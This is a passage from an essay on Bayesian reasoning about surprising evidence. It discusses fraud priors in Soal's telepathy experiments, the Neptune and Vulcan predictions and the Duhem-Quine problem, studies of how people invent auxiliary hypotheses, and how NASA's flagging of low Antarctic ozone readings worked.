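which is about 10^136. Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at one in ten billion, and even that prior would disappear under such a ratio.

Jaynes's point was that real readers always have a third hypothesis. He called it deception, but he meant it to cover innocent slips in record keeping, Stewart amusing herself with a hidden mirror, the experimenters leaving out her bad days, and outright forgery. Any of these could produce 9,410 hits about as easily as telepathy could. The likelihoods of telepathy and deceit are then equal and cancel, which leaves

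odds of telepathy against deceit = prior of telepathy / prior of deceit

This is Hume's rule again. The number of guesses does not appear in it.

Suppose a reader assigns a prior probability of one in a million to telepathy, one in a thousand to a particular team having made a serious error or cheated, and the rest to chance. The table shows how these probabilities change as hits come in at Stewart's rate.

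| Guesses reported | Chance | Telepathy | Error or deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 94% | 0.006% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 0.08% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 37,100 | effectively 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At first the data make chance less probable and both telepathy and deceit more probable. But this reader began by thinking deceit a thousand times more probable than telepathy, and the data don't change that ratio, so the probability of telepathy can never rise above about one in a thousand. It reaches that ceiling by 2,000 guesses, and the other 35,100 don't raise it further. A more astonishing score would make this reader more certain that something went wrong.

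Jaynes goes further and writes that sensational evidence has the opposite of its intended effect. He cites the mathematician Laplace, who thought that people who tell of miracles reduce belief in them. That doesn't happen in the table, where telepathy ends up a thousand times more probable than it began. Belief in telepathy would fall only if the data were more typical of deceit than of telepathy. The inserted digits that Markwick found were evidence of that sort. A cheat who fills gaps once he knows the guesses will produce hits in those places, but a telepath wouldn't be expected to do better there than elsewhere.

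After reading Soal's report, a reader will favour whichever alternative to chance had the higher prior. A reader who reversed the two figures, with telepathy at one in a thousand and Soal's dishonesty at one in a million, would finish 99.9 per cent sure of telepathy. Before the report, both readers were almost certain that successful card guessers were just lucky. Afterwards each is nearly certain of something the other thinks absurd, a sharper split than psychologists reported in 1979 among readers of studies on capital punishment. Many parapsychologists thought they knew Soal, and something like the second reader's view may explain why so many of them were unmoved by Scott and Haskell in 1973.

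### A second team

More guesses from the same team do not help, but guesses from a different team can. If telepathy is real, both teams should succeed. If it is not, both must have gone wrong, and if they have nothing in common the probability of that is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. That equals the prior of telepathy, so two successful teams make the odds even. In general, after k teams,

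odds of telepathy against deceit = (1/1,000,000) / (1/1,000)^k

With three teams, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of telepathy. Jaynes's much lower prior of one in ten billion makes little difference, because three teams would leave the odds at 1 to 10 and a fourth would bring them to 100 to 1.

This assumes that an honest team would certainly succeed if telepathy were real. If it would succeed only half the time, each success is half as strong as evidence, and failures begin to count against telepathy. The failures included J. G. Pratt's tests of Stewart in the United States, which produced scores at chance, and Goldney's 1960 tests of Shackleton, which also found nothing. But Stewart had reportedly lost her powers by the time Pratt tested her, and anyone who accepts that explanation can discount his result. The explanation is an auxiliary assumption, an extra premise that protects the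 main claim, similar to those astronomers made when they proposed Neptune and Vulcan.

The multiplication is valid only if the teams' errors are independent. If learning of fraud in the first team would raise a reader's probability of fraud in the second from one in a thousand to one in ten, two successes leave the odds at 100 to 1 against telepathy, far from even. The teams might share a statistical mistake, a method of shuffling, a teacher, a strong wish for ESP to be real, or a journal that prints successes and rejects failures. The next table adds a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw that would give every team a false success.

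| Teams reporting success | Probability of telepathy, nothing shared | Probability of telepathy, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 1% |

If the teams may share a flaw, the probability of telepathy again has a ceiling, now 1 per cent, which more teams of the same kind cannot raise. Passing it requires making the shared flaw less probable than telepathy, for example by having a team with different methods and different hopes run the experiments.

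Soal's successes with his two star subjects, Shackleton and Stewart, count as one because he ran both series of experiments and had the chance to alter the records of both. They can look independent because he also had a number of agents, two main co-workers and many witnesses. Someone who counted them as two independent successes would have put telepathy at even odds.

Rhine saw that the argument had to rest on independent work. In *The Experiment Should Fit the Hypothesis*, he claimed that readers could set aside all his and Soal's work and still have scores of studies with good safeguards, even against fraud. Williams makes a similar case today from nearly 1,300 studies across many laboratories, whose combined results would almost never occur by chance. He complains that recent critics, such as Reber and Alcock, dismiss these studies without identifying a flaw in them.

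The tiny probabilities Williams cites rule out chance, the explanation that concerns sceptics least. The choice between telepathy and error depends on whether the laboratories' errors are independent. They might not be, because a habit such as reporting only the better results could spread through many honest laboratories. Williams relies on a review by Cardeña, which found that selective reporting could not readily explain the results. A sceptic can go on doubting without finding the flaw, as long as a shared flaw remains more probable than telepathy. But the sceptic should be able to describe a study that would make such a flaw improbable, since otherwise no evidence could ever count in favour of telepathy.

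### Would this reasoning reject every discovery?

The psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Michael Scriven (1956) objected at once in *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, comparing Price to a man who called Michelson and Morley liars. The two physicists had tried in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, and had found no sign of it. At the time, the evidence for the existing theory was stronger than the evidence that the two men were truthful. Meehl and Scriven argued that, by Price's reasoning, physicists should have disbelieved Michelson and Morley.

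Whether a single report should convince readers of a discovery depends on how improbable the discovery seemed beforehand. If error or deceit has a prior of one in a thousand, one report is enough to make any claim with a higher prior more probable than not. A claim that starts at one in a hundred comes out at 10 to 1 in favour. Most new results in science are of this kind, and readers accept them from one competent team. Readers have reason to doubt a report only when the claim seems less probable than a bad experiment, and only until independent teams have checked it. Other physicists repeated Michelson and Morley's experiment with their own instruments, so nobody had to rely on the two men's honesty for long.

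D.W. (1956) made a similar argument in *Extrasensory Perception*, an editorial in the same issue of *Science*. D.W. argued that ESP's conflict with accepted science made it highly improbable but not necessarily false, and that new evidence could change that. Jaynes likewise thought that a prior of zero would be "too dogmatic".

Jaynes had faced similar disbelief himself. In the late 1980s he and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a way of estimating frequencies in decaying signals, such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance. He thought readers would have believed them at once if they had claimed 50 per cent better resolution, but they claimed improvements of several orders of magnitude, and readers took them for charlatans. So they gave away their computer programs, and doubters ran the method on their own data. Each doubter then had independent results that he had no reason to think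 dishonest, and the method won acceptance.

Jaynes concluded more generally that a person may tell the truth and still be disbelieved by people who are reasoning correctly. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky. They changed their minds only after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. The earlier witnesses had been right, and although their critics had not necessarily reasoned badly, they had been slow to investigate.

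Price demanded a committee to try to shorten this delay for ESP. Meehl and Scriven called such a jury unnecessary, because by Price's own rule a reader should sooner believe that the jurors were lying than that the experiment had worked. They also joked about twelve clergymen judging a cardsharps' convention. Price replied that they should ask for a larger jury. He was right if jurors err independently. Twelve jurors, each with a one in ten chance of being fooled or bribed, would all fail together once in a trillion times. But a good conjuror can fool a whole room with one trick, so twelve jurors may be hardly better than one.

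In 1948, while Soal was still testing Stewart, the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested using simple recording devices and other mechanical aids. A machine that recorded each guess and target as it happened would have made later changes to the sheets much harder to hide, and so made deceit less likely without a second team. Price quotes Soal as saying he sent Skinner "a calm, but perfectly devastating reply". Soal went on writing the scores down by hand.

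## Neptune and Vulcan

Twice in the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used an auxiliary assumption to save Newton's theory of gravitation from a failed prediction, much as defenders of telepathy could explain away Gloria Stewart's failure with Pratt. In 1846 he attributed the odd motion of Uranus to an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. In 1859 he proposed that unseen matter near the Sun was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and within months he announced a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

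### Two wayward orbits

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that it strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. According to MacTutor's *Le Verrier*, the standard tables of 1821 were off by two arcminutes twenty years later. That is about a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon, and far larger than the errors of observation.

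Le Verrier took up the problem in 1845. His first memoir, of 10 November, showed that no change to the masses or orbits of the known planets would remove the discrepancy (Whitmore 2026, *The Uranus Problem*). On 31 August 1846 he gave the French Academy of Sciences a position for an unknown planet, and he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory to ask for a search. Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune on 23 September, in under an hour and within one degree of the predicted position, according to the American Physical Society. Two days later Galle wrote back, "The planet whose position you predicted really exists" (quoted in Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). John Couch Adams had independently made a similar calculation in England.

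Mercury at first seemed to be another success. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, reports that Le Verrier predicted the start of Mercury's passage across the Sun in May 1845 to within 18 seconds, while the Berlin tables were off by 77 seconds. But by 1859, after analysing many more observations, he had found that Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the Sun, was moving forward faster than the known planets could explain. He calculated that they should move it 526.7 arcseconds a century, and found that it moved 38 arcseconds more. Simon Newcomb raised the excess to 42.95 arcseconds in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. At that rate, the excess takes about 4,200 years to equal the apparent width of the Moon.

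Le Verrier calculated that a planet about the size of Mercury, orbiting closer to the Sun, could produce the excess. Since astronomers should have noticed a planet that large, he thought a ring of small bodies was more likely. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had watched a black dot cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier took a train to his village, questioned him, and on 2 January 1860 announced the planet to the Academy. From Lescarbault's rough timings he calculated that it circled the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours.

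Another French astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, replied that he had been studying the Sun from Brazil at that moment, through a telescope twice as powerful, and had seen nothing cross it. Amateurs sent in further sightings, many of them undated. Le Verrier adjusted Vulcan's orbit to fit them and predicted new crossings. When these did not happen, he adjusted it again. He died in 1877, still convinced that Vulcan existed, as Gershman (2018) notes in *How to never be wrong*. During a total eclipse a year later, two experienced American observers each reported unknown objects near the Sun, but the objects' positions did not match.

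*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) lists the search for Vulcan as one reason for eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908. After the 1908 expedition, astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California declared the question closed. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's account of gravity, explained the extra 43 arcseconds without any unseen matter.

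### Which assumption is at fault?

To predict the path of Uranus from Newton's law, astronomers also need the masses of the other planets, and they must assume that their telescopes are reliable and that no other large body is near enough to matter. If the prediction fails, the law or at least one of these other premises is false, but the failure alone does not show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in physics, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to all beliefs. It also allows people to doubt the count after an unwelcome election result, or the experimenter after an unwelcome telepathy score.

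Probability theory offers a way to share out the blame. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, worked out a simple formula for it in 2001. Suppose the theory and one auxiliary assumption together rule out what observers saw, and that what they saw is equally probable in every other case. Then, writing P(aux) for the probability of the auxiliary given that the theory is true,

new P(theory) = P(theory) × (1 − P(aux)) / (1 − P(aux) × P(theory))

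If the theory is true, the observation can occur only if the auxiliary is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − P(aux), and the observation multiplies the odds of the theory by that amount.

Suppose the auxiliary assumption, that no unknown planet is disturbing Uranus, has a probability of 60 per cent whether or not the theory is true. The failed prediction multiplies the theory's odds by 0.4. If the theory starts at 99 per cent, it falls to odds of 39.6 to 1, or 97.5 per cent, and the auxiliary falls from 60 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If the theory starts at 70 per cent, it falls to 48 per cent, and the auxiliary falls only to 31 per cent. So the better established the theory is, the more the failed prediction lowers the probability of the auxiliary.

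Blaming auxiliary hypotheses cannot protect a theory for ever. If a scientist is 99 per cent sure of a theory and its predictions fail five times, each time with a new auxiliary held at 60 per cent, confidence in the theory falls to about even odds. Auxiliaries that the scientist is surer of give less protection. With an auxiliary held at 95 per cent, a single failure lowers confidence in the theory from 99 per cent to 83 per cent.

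### The speeding Moon

The philosopher Jon Dorling did a similar calculation for another failed prediction of Newton's theory. Old records showed that the Moon was very slowly speeding up. Laplace derived the effect from Newton's theory, and scientists celebrated it as a great success. Then Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer fitted the observations. Yet scientists treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment. Dorling (1982) argues in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that they were reasoning correctly.

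The auxiliary here is that nothing was altering the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If tides, for instance, slow the Earth's spin, days get longer and the Moon seems to move faster. Dorling gives Newton's theory 90 per cent and this auxiliary 60 per cent, and treats the two as independent, which leaves four possibilities:

- Both are true (54 per cent). The observation rules this out.
- The theory is true and the auxiliary false (36 per cent). Something is slowing the Earth, which can account for the observation.
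- The theory is false and the auxiliary true (6 per cent). Some rival to Newton must explain the Moon without help from the Earth. Dorling estimates that only one-fiftieth of the belief in rivals belongs to theories that could, so only 0.12 per cent survives.
- Both are false (4 per cent). This survives too.

The theory accounts for 36 of the remaining 40.12 percentage points, so its probability falls from 90 per cent to 89.7, while the auxiliary's falls from 60 to 0.3. The scientists were right to blame the auxiliary, since tidal friction does slow the Earth.

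The result depends mostly on the one-fiftieth. On Strevens's assumptions, none of the third possibility would be ruled out, and the theory's probability would fall to 78 per cent. The table compares this case with some of Dorling's other examples.

| Theory before | Auxiliary before | Rivals that can explain the result | Theory after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 2% | 89.7% | 0.3% |
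| 90% | 99% | 2% | 75% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 2% | 56% | 7% |
| 90% | 60% | all | 78% | 13% |

In the second and third rows, the auxiliary starts out more probable than the theory, yet its probability still falls more. Dorling concludes that the most probable of several assumptions will not generally lose the least probability. Newton's theory was protected because nearly every rival had as much trouble explaining the Moon's motion. Marx's theory had no such protection when he predicted that workers' living standards would fall in the long run, because almost any rival theory would have allowed for them to rise.

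Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman raised a related objection to Strevens in 2005, arguing that his simplification assumes much more than it seems to. His formula holds only if the observation bears on the theory solely by showing that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. Strevens had acknowledged this condition but thought exceptions were probably rare. The Moon is an exception by Dorling's estimate, and so is Mercury after 1915, when a rival theory predicted the size of the excess. The formula is still useful for showing how a strong theory shifts blame to the auxiliary, but its exact figures are not very reliable unless the rivals explain the observation about as well as the theory does with a changed auxiliary.

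### Should a strong theory count as evidence against an auxiliary?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1997) rejects the whole approach in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*. She calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem in which one takes a verdict that scientists reached and finds probabilities that would justify it. If the probabilities of Newton's theory and the assumption about the Earth were swapped, the same arithmetic would lead to rejecting the theory and keeping the assumption. She also doubts that anyone could justify giving Newton's theory a prior probability of 90 per cent, since this leaves only 10 per cent for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of.

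Mayo's deeper objection is that confidence in Newton's theory is no evidence about the tides. Scientists who want to blame tidal friction must show that it is large enough to explain the discrepancy. In her terms, the claim must pass a severe test, one that it would very probably have failed if it were false. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart to find the fault, as a watchmaker can with a watch. Mayo accepts the comparison but replies that a doctor can still test for one disease without listing all the others.

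She illustrates this with the 1919 eclipse, when British astronomers measured how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice as much bending as Newton's law would if light had mass, and the measurements favoured Einstein. The physicist Ludwik Silberstein pointed to a portrait of Newton and urged colleagues to be very careful about altering his law. By then even staunch Newtonians accepted that the bending was real, so the dispute shifted to whether something other than the Sun's gravity had caused it, and each proposed cause could be checked separately.

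Bayesians can accept much of this. On Dorling's figures, a failed prediction is itself strong evidence against the auxiliary, but the resulting confidence is only as reliable as the prior and the estimate of what rivals could explain. Dorling admits that both are guesses about nineteenth-century opinion, though he found that the conclusion held across a wide range of them. An independent test of the auxiliary depends much less on such guesses, and Neptune and Vulcan show how much that matters.

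### Telling the planets apart without hindsight

Unseen matter near the Sun was a sensible first guess in September 1859, even though Einstein later made Vulcan unnecessary. Le Verrier reasoned about Mercury much as he had about Uranus, and that method had recently led to the discovery of Neptune. He had checked his calculation thoroughly, and no rival theory of gravity explained Mercury's excess precession.

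Even so, an astronomer could already have given Vulcan a lower prior than Neptune. A faint planet beyond Uranus could easily have escaped notice, but a body near the Sun would regularly cross the Sun's face, and people had been looking. The German amateur Heinrich Schwabe watched the Sun on every clear day from 1826 to 1843, hoping to find such a planet, and never did. Le Verrier himself preferred a ring of small bodies, which shows that he saw this difficulty.

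The larger difference was in what each proposal allowed astronomers to test. The unseen planet's pull on Uranus changed as Uranus moved past it, so Le Verrier could use the errors to calculate where it was in the sky. If there was an undiscovered planet but his calculation was worthless, the chance that the planet would lie within a degree of his predicted position along the zodiac, the band of sky where the planets move, was about one in 180. A single night's search was therefore a severe test of his explanation, and it passed.

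As *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) explains, Mercury's excess, a steady drift, constrained Vulcan's mass and distance from the Sun together, so a heavier planet closer in or a lighter one farther out would have explained it equally well. The drift didn't show where Vulcan was, so astronomers had to search everywhere it might be, and a night without a sighting proved little. Lescarbault's report seemed to supply the missing position, and it let Le Verrier forecast when Vulcan would next cross the Sun. Those forecasts were risky predictions, like the one about Neptune, and they failed. Changing the orbit after each failure preserved the hypothesis but meant that the next failure would also be weak evidence against it.

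The sightings were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. Because the Sun has sunspots, anyone who watches it long enough will see small dark spots whether or not Vulcan exists. After a famous astronomer announced a planet, more people looked for it and reported sightings. Liais's report was stronger evidence, because if Lescarbault had really seen a planet, Liais should have seen it too. Le Verrier had more reason to give up Lescarbault's dot than the whole idea of unseen matter, but he continued to believe in both.

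How long should a reasonable astronomer have kept believing in unseen matter? Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of 99 per cent, thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of unseen matter near the Sun, and uses Dorling's figure of one-fiftieth for the rival theories. After learning of Mercury's excess precession, the astronomer is almost certain that the matter exists. Suppose also that each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding the matter if it exists, and that every search fails.

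| Failed searches | Newton's theory | Unseen matter near the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | 76% | 77% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% |

After two failures, the astronomer is still 97 per cent sure that unseen matter exists, and has made no mistake. This belief collapses over the next three failures, and so does belief in Newton's theory, which cannot explain Mercury's orbit without unseen matter.

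Real astronomers had reason to change their minds more slowly. The searches were not independent, since all of them would have missed matter spread as fine dust. Newton's defenders also had other auxiliary hypotheses, such as a slightly flattened Sun. And the table rests on the assumption that some unknown rival would explain the excess, which is the kind of guess Mayo distrusts. Even so, *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* records that by the last decades of the century some scientists were still looking for matter inside Mercury's orbit while others were trying to change the law of gravitation.

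The case for Vulcan was already weak by 1908, before general relativity. General relativity weakened it further by predicting the 43 arcseconds with no freedom to adjust the figure, whereas unseen matter could have explained 20 or 60 just as easily by changing the amount of matter. Dorling notes that such precision hardly matters when a prediction fails but counts heavily when it succeeds. He estimates that getting a figure right to within 10 per cent, and in the right direction, is worth a factor of about 20. Even so, *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* records that some critics of relativity went on promoting Vulcan, and that later eclipse expeditions still looked for it.

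### Do ordinary people reason like this?

Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that a reasoner who followed Bayes's rule and could call on auxiliary assumptions would show much of the belief persistence that psychologists usually attribute to motivated reasoning. He accepts that motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they want to, also happens. On his account, an *ad hoc* assumption, one invented to deal with a particular failure, has a low prior but makes the awkward evidence very probable, and good and bad assumptions differ only in their priors and in how probable they make the evidence.

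The theory is as well protected as Strevens's formula implies only if the reasoner starts with a strong belief in it and two other conditions hold. First, only a few auxiliaries are plausible, so that when the usual one fails, belief moves to the few that fit. Second, each auxiliary predicts the evidence almost with certainty. If the replacement auxiliaries instead gave the observation only a 25 per cent chance, while the theory's rivals still predicted it with certainty, the 99 per cent theory would fall to 91 per cent instead of 97.5, and the 70 per cent theory to 19 instead of 48.

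Gershman cites experiments suggesting that people meet these conditions. When participants were asked for rules that might pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, they mostly proposed narrow ones, such as the prime numbers, and 83 per cent of their rules covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, not that it was unreliable. These results concern the inputs to the calculation and don't show that people weight them correctly. Gershman adds that the conditions will hold more for some topics and some people than for others.

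In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) repeated an unpublished study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to examine how often people use auxiliary hypotheses. Participants read a sketch of a student, Tom W., which a psychologist had supposedly based on tests of uncertain validity. The sketch described Tom as clever and orderly, with a liking for neat systems and little sympathy for other people. Participants ranked the subjects he might be studying, then learned that he was training to teach handicapped children and explained how this fitted with the sketch.

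The simplest answer was that the sketch was wrong, and participants knew that the tests might not be valid. Only 8 per cent gave that answer. Three-quarters made up something new about Tom, for example that he had a hard childhood and wanted to help other children. The researchers added a story about social life and one about the physical world, and the 119 participants explained all three stories.

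| Story | Invented an auxiliary | Blamed the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 75% | 8% |
| Social | 47% | 42% |
| Physical | 35% | 60% |

Kahneman and Tversky found that fewer than one in five people blamed the report. The new study found the same for the Tom W. story but not for the other two. Across all three stories, people invented an auxiliary hypothesis 52 per cent of the time and blamed the report 37 per cent of the time.

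Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest that beliefs about the physical world need less protection because they matter less to people's sense of who they are. This seems implausible for Tom W., a stranger whose character threatened no one. A simpler explanation is that hidden facts are easier to invent about a person than about a physical object. Strevens's formula also implies that the more firmly the report had seemed to rule out the truth, the more people should blame it. The results don't support this. Participants' initial ranking of the true outcome made no clear difference overall, and in the physical story, compared with the personality one, people who had thought the truth more likely were more inclined to blame the report.

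A second experiment gave 29 people pairs of conflicting reports, for instance about an election candidate or a criminal trial, from sources that were clearly trustworthy or clearly untrustworthy. The two sources were both trustworthy, both untrustworthy, or one of each in either order. When they differed, participants could have resolved the conflict by believing the more trustworthy one. Participants invented an auxiliary hypothesis in 27 per cent of cases overall, and most often, in 38 per cent, when a trustworthy source contradicted an untrustworthy one. The researchers found no effect of credibility, but with so few people they could have missed a sizeable one.

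Neither experiment measured how much confidence people lost in the original report. Someone who wrote that Tom had a hard childhood may also have come to trust the sketch less. Inventing a childhood for Tom was not necessarily poor reasoning, since people do have reasons for surprising choices. Le Verrier had also begun by imagining something unseen to explain a surprise. But Galle could test Le Verrier's idea by pointing a telescope at the place where Neptune should be, whereas the participants had no way to find out about Tom's childhood.

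## The satellite readings of the Antarctic ozone hole

In 1984, NASA scientists wanted an independent check on their satellite, which had begun to show less ozone over Antarctica than anyone had ever reliably measured. They compared its readings with those from the only Antarctic ground station whose figures they had, but that station wrongly showed normal ozone.

An expectation about ozone slowed NASA down, but the version of the story many people know is mostly false. In that version, NASA's software threw the low readings away and nobody there noticed until British scientists announced the ozone hole.

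### The readings from Halley Bay

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer. Scientists measure the total amount overhead in Dobson units, named after G. M. B. Dobson, who designed the standard ground instrument. One unit equals a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.

British observers at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, took their first readings in 1956. The spring values, which the American atmospheric agency NOAA puts at around 300 units, were about 150 units below what Dobson expected from Arctic measurements. In a passage reprinted by the British Antarctic Survey, he recalled assuming that the observer had made a large mistake or that the instrument had developed a fault. When the same pattern returned a year later, he accepted that Antarctica was different. Winter winds circling the pole kept ozone low until they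 broke up in November.

By the early 1980s the spring ozone values were much lower. Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey plotted the October averages and took them to his senior colleague Joseph Farman, who asked for proof that the instrument had not drifted. Farman told Norton (1999), in *Joseph Farman*, that he and Brian Gardiner spent a Sunday in November 1984 going through the most reliable observations, made by pointing the instrument straight at the Sun. In the early years, ozone levels had been about the same after the dark polar winter as before it. Now they were far lower after the winter, but readings at other times of year looked reasonable. Routine tests with standard lamps also showed no fault large enough to explain the drop.

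Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin sent *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* to *Nature* on Christmas Eve 1984. Farman remembered one referee replying that the result was impossible but should be published if true. In the paper, published in May 1985, they suggested that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues put the spring loss at Halley Bay at about 30 per cent in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*.

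### What NASA did with the low values

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried an ozone-mapping instrument since 1978. The German statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing that NASA would have found the hole first if its statistical software had not suppressed the low readings. Nobody he asked could supply any facts, so he wrote to NASA. The IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) prints the reply from Richard McPeters, head of the Ozone Processing Team.

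McPeters wrote that the software flagged any value below 180 units as possibly wrong but never deleted data. He thought the flag reasonable, since nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. The instrument took 50 million readings a year, and a small fraction were bound to be bad. According to McPeters, the story that data had been discarded began when a colleague gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

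Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give a further reason for the flags. To calculate total ozone from reflected ultraviolet light, the program needed a standard profile of how ozone varies with height. Its 21 profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so it could not reliably process a reading far outside that range, whatever the cause. The team later worked around this limit by extrapolating from the lowest profiles.

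Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not reach the data for October 1983 until June 1984 (July, in McPeters's letter). They noticed a sudden rise in flags for low ozone. They first suspected a fault in the instrument, which NASA had designed to last one year and was now in its sixth. They looked for ground measurements to compare, but Halley Bay had not sent its figures to the world archive. That left the Amundsen-Scott station at the South Pole, which the team had long trusted. It reported 300 units, while the satellite showed less than 180.

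The station's scientists announced in 1986 that the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. Farman doubted this explanation because he thought such a mistake would have produced nonsense instead of steady, plausible values, but he had no better one. In October 1984 the station sent new figures that agreed with the satellite's. Pawan Bhartia told Hansen (2012, *Discovering the ozone hole*) that by December the team had a "high degree of confidence" that the effect was real. That month they submitted a summary to a conference in Prague, where they showed the first map of the hole in August 1985.

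These accounts come from people explaining their own delay, but the conference summary is good evidence for them because the team submitted it about five months before the British paper appeared. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who had often told the popular version himself, checked it for the blog RealClimate and concluded that poor communication did more harm than the algorithm. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values at Halley Bay, but his letter went to a group that worked with balloons.

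Farman was harsher in an interview quoted in the comments on RealClimate. He said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking at the flags, though he granted that NASA had kept the data. His complaint does not fit the account of Bhartia and McPeters, in which the October 1983 data had no flags until the team processed them in June 1984, and the team then found the problem within hours.

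*Discovering the ozone hole* (Kleespies, 2015) describes an earlier hint in data that an older satellite had gathered in 1970 and 1971. Kleespies worked on the data as a young programmer. In the winter of 1978 he mapped the places where the program had failed, in some cases because ozone came out below a limit he remembers as 200 units. The failures were mostly over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed his maps for most of an hour without settling what they meant. Kleespies considers them an early sign of the hole, but the data were older than the first signs at Halley Bay, which the British Antarctic Survey dates to 1976. The failures may have been errors, since noise affects the readings more when the Sun is low. If so, they gave the team some reason to expect errors there.

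### An expectation built into an instrument

A rule for rejecting outliers, readings that lie far from the rest, always depends on a prior, because whoever writes the rule must assume how much the real quantity varies and how often the instrument fails. Farman told Norton that nobody can reject data without some idea of what the data should look like, but he thought it dangerous to take this too far. His team compared ozone with the air temperature at a certain height. In spring the two normally moved together, so if ozone jumped and the temperature did not, he suspected the ozone reading.

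An example shows how such a rule works. Suppose that scientists expect about 300 units of ozone, with a standard deviation of 20, and that normal reading errors have a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that 2 per cent of readings are faults, which can give any value from 0 to 600 with equal probability. Sound readings will then centre on 300 with a standard deviation of 22.4, which combines the two spreads. For any reading,

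odds of a fault = (0.02 / 0.98) × (probability of that reading from a fault / probability of that reading from a sound measurement)

A sound measurement is 2.2 times as likely as a faulty one to give a reading of 260. Sound measurements are also 49 times as common, so the odds are 106 to 1 that a reading of 260 is sound. A faulty measurement is about 2,060 times as likely as a sound one to give a reading of 200, so even though faults are rarer, the odds are 42 to 1 that a reading of 200 is faulty.

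The best estimate of the ozone level is an average of two figures, weighted by these probabilities. The figure for a faulty reading is 300. The figure for a sound reading is four-fifths of the way from 300 to the reading, because the expectation is less precise than the measurement.

| Reading | Probability of a fault | Best estimate of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 0.3% | 284 |
| 260 | 1% | 268 |
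| 240 | 7% | 255 |
| 220 | 53% | 270 |
| 200 | 98% | 298 |
| 180 | 99.97% | 300 |

Up to a point, a lower reading lowers the estimate more. The effect is greatest at a reading of about 235, which lowers the estimate by 46 units, and shrinks quickly for readings below that. A reading of 180 leaves the estimate almost unchanged. This never happens in Brody's voter model, because the noise there is normally distributed and a more extreme reading always moves the voter further.

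A cut-off such as NASA's 180 units is a rough version of the same calculation. In the example, readings below about 221 units are more likely to be faulty than sound, so a programmer who wanted a simple rule would flag them all. The rule would be right nearly every time as long as the assumptions about ozone held.

### Which gives way, the prior or the reading?

The statisticians Philip Dawid, in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan, in 1979, worked out the general result. When a reading conflicts badly with a prior, the estimate stays close to whichever has the thinner tails, meaning the one that gives less probability to extreme values. In the example, the readings have heavy tails because a fault can produce almost any value. The prior has thin tails because it is a normal distribution, which makes it extremely improbable that the real ozone is 100 units from its average. The estimate therefore stays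 close to the prior.

The outcome reverses if the 2 per cent applies to the atmosphere instead of the instrument. Suppose the instrument never fails, but there is a 2 per cent chance that something unknown has happened to the ozone, which could then be anywhere from 0 to 600. By the same arithmetic, a reading of 200 gives odds of 42 to 1 that something unknown has happened, and the best estimate of the ozone is about 200.

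If both distributions are normal, a reading of 200 produces an estimate of 220, which is four standard deviations from what the scientists expected and two from what they measured. If instead the atmosphere and the instrument each have a 2 per cent chance of behaving abnormally, the reading leaves an abnormal atmosphere and a faulty instrument equally probable. The ozone is either about 300 or about 200, and the scientists need more evidence to tell which.

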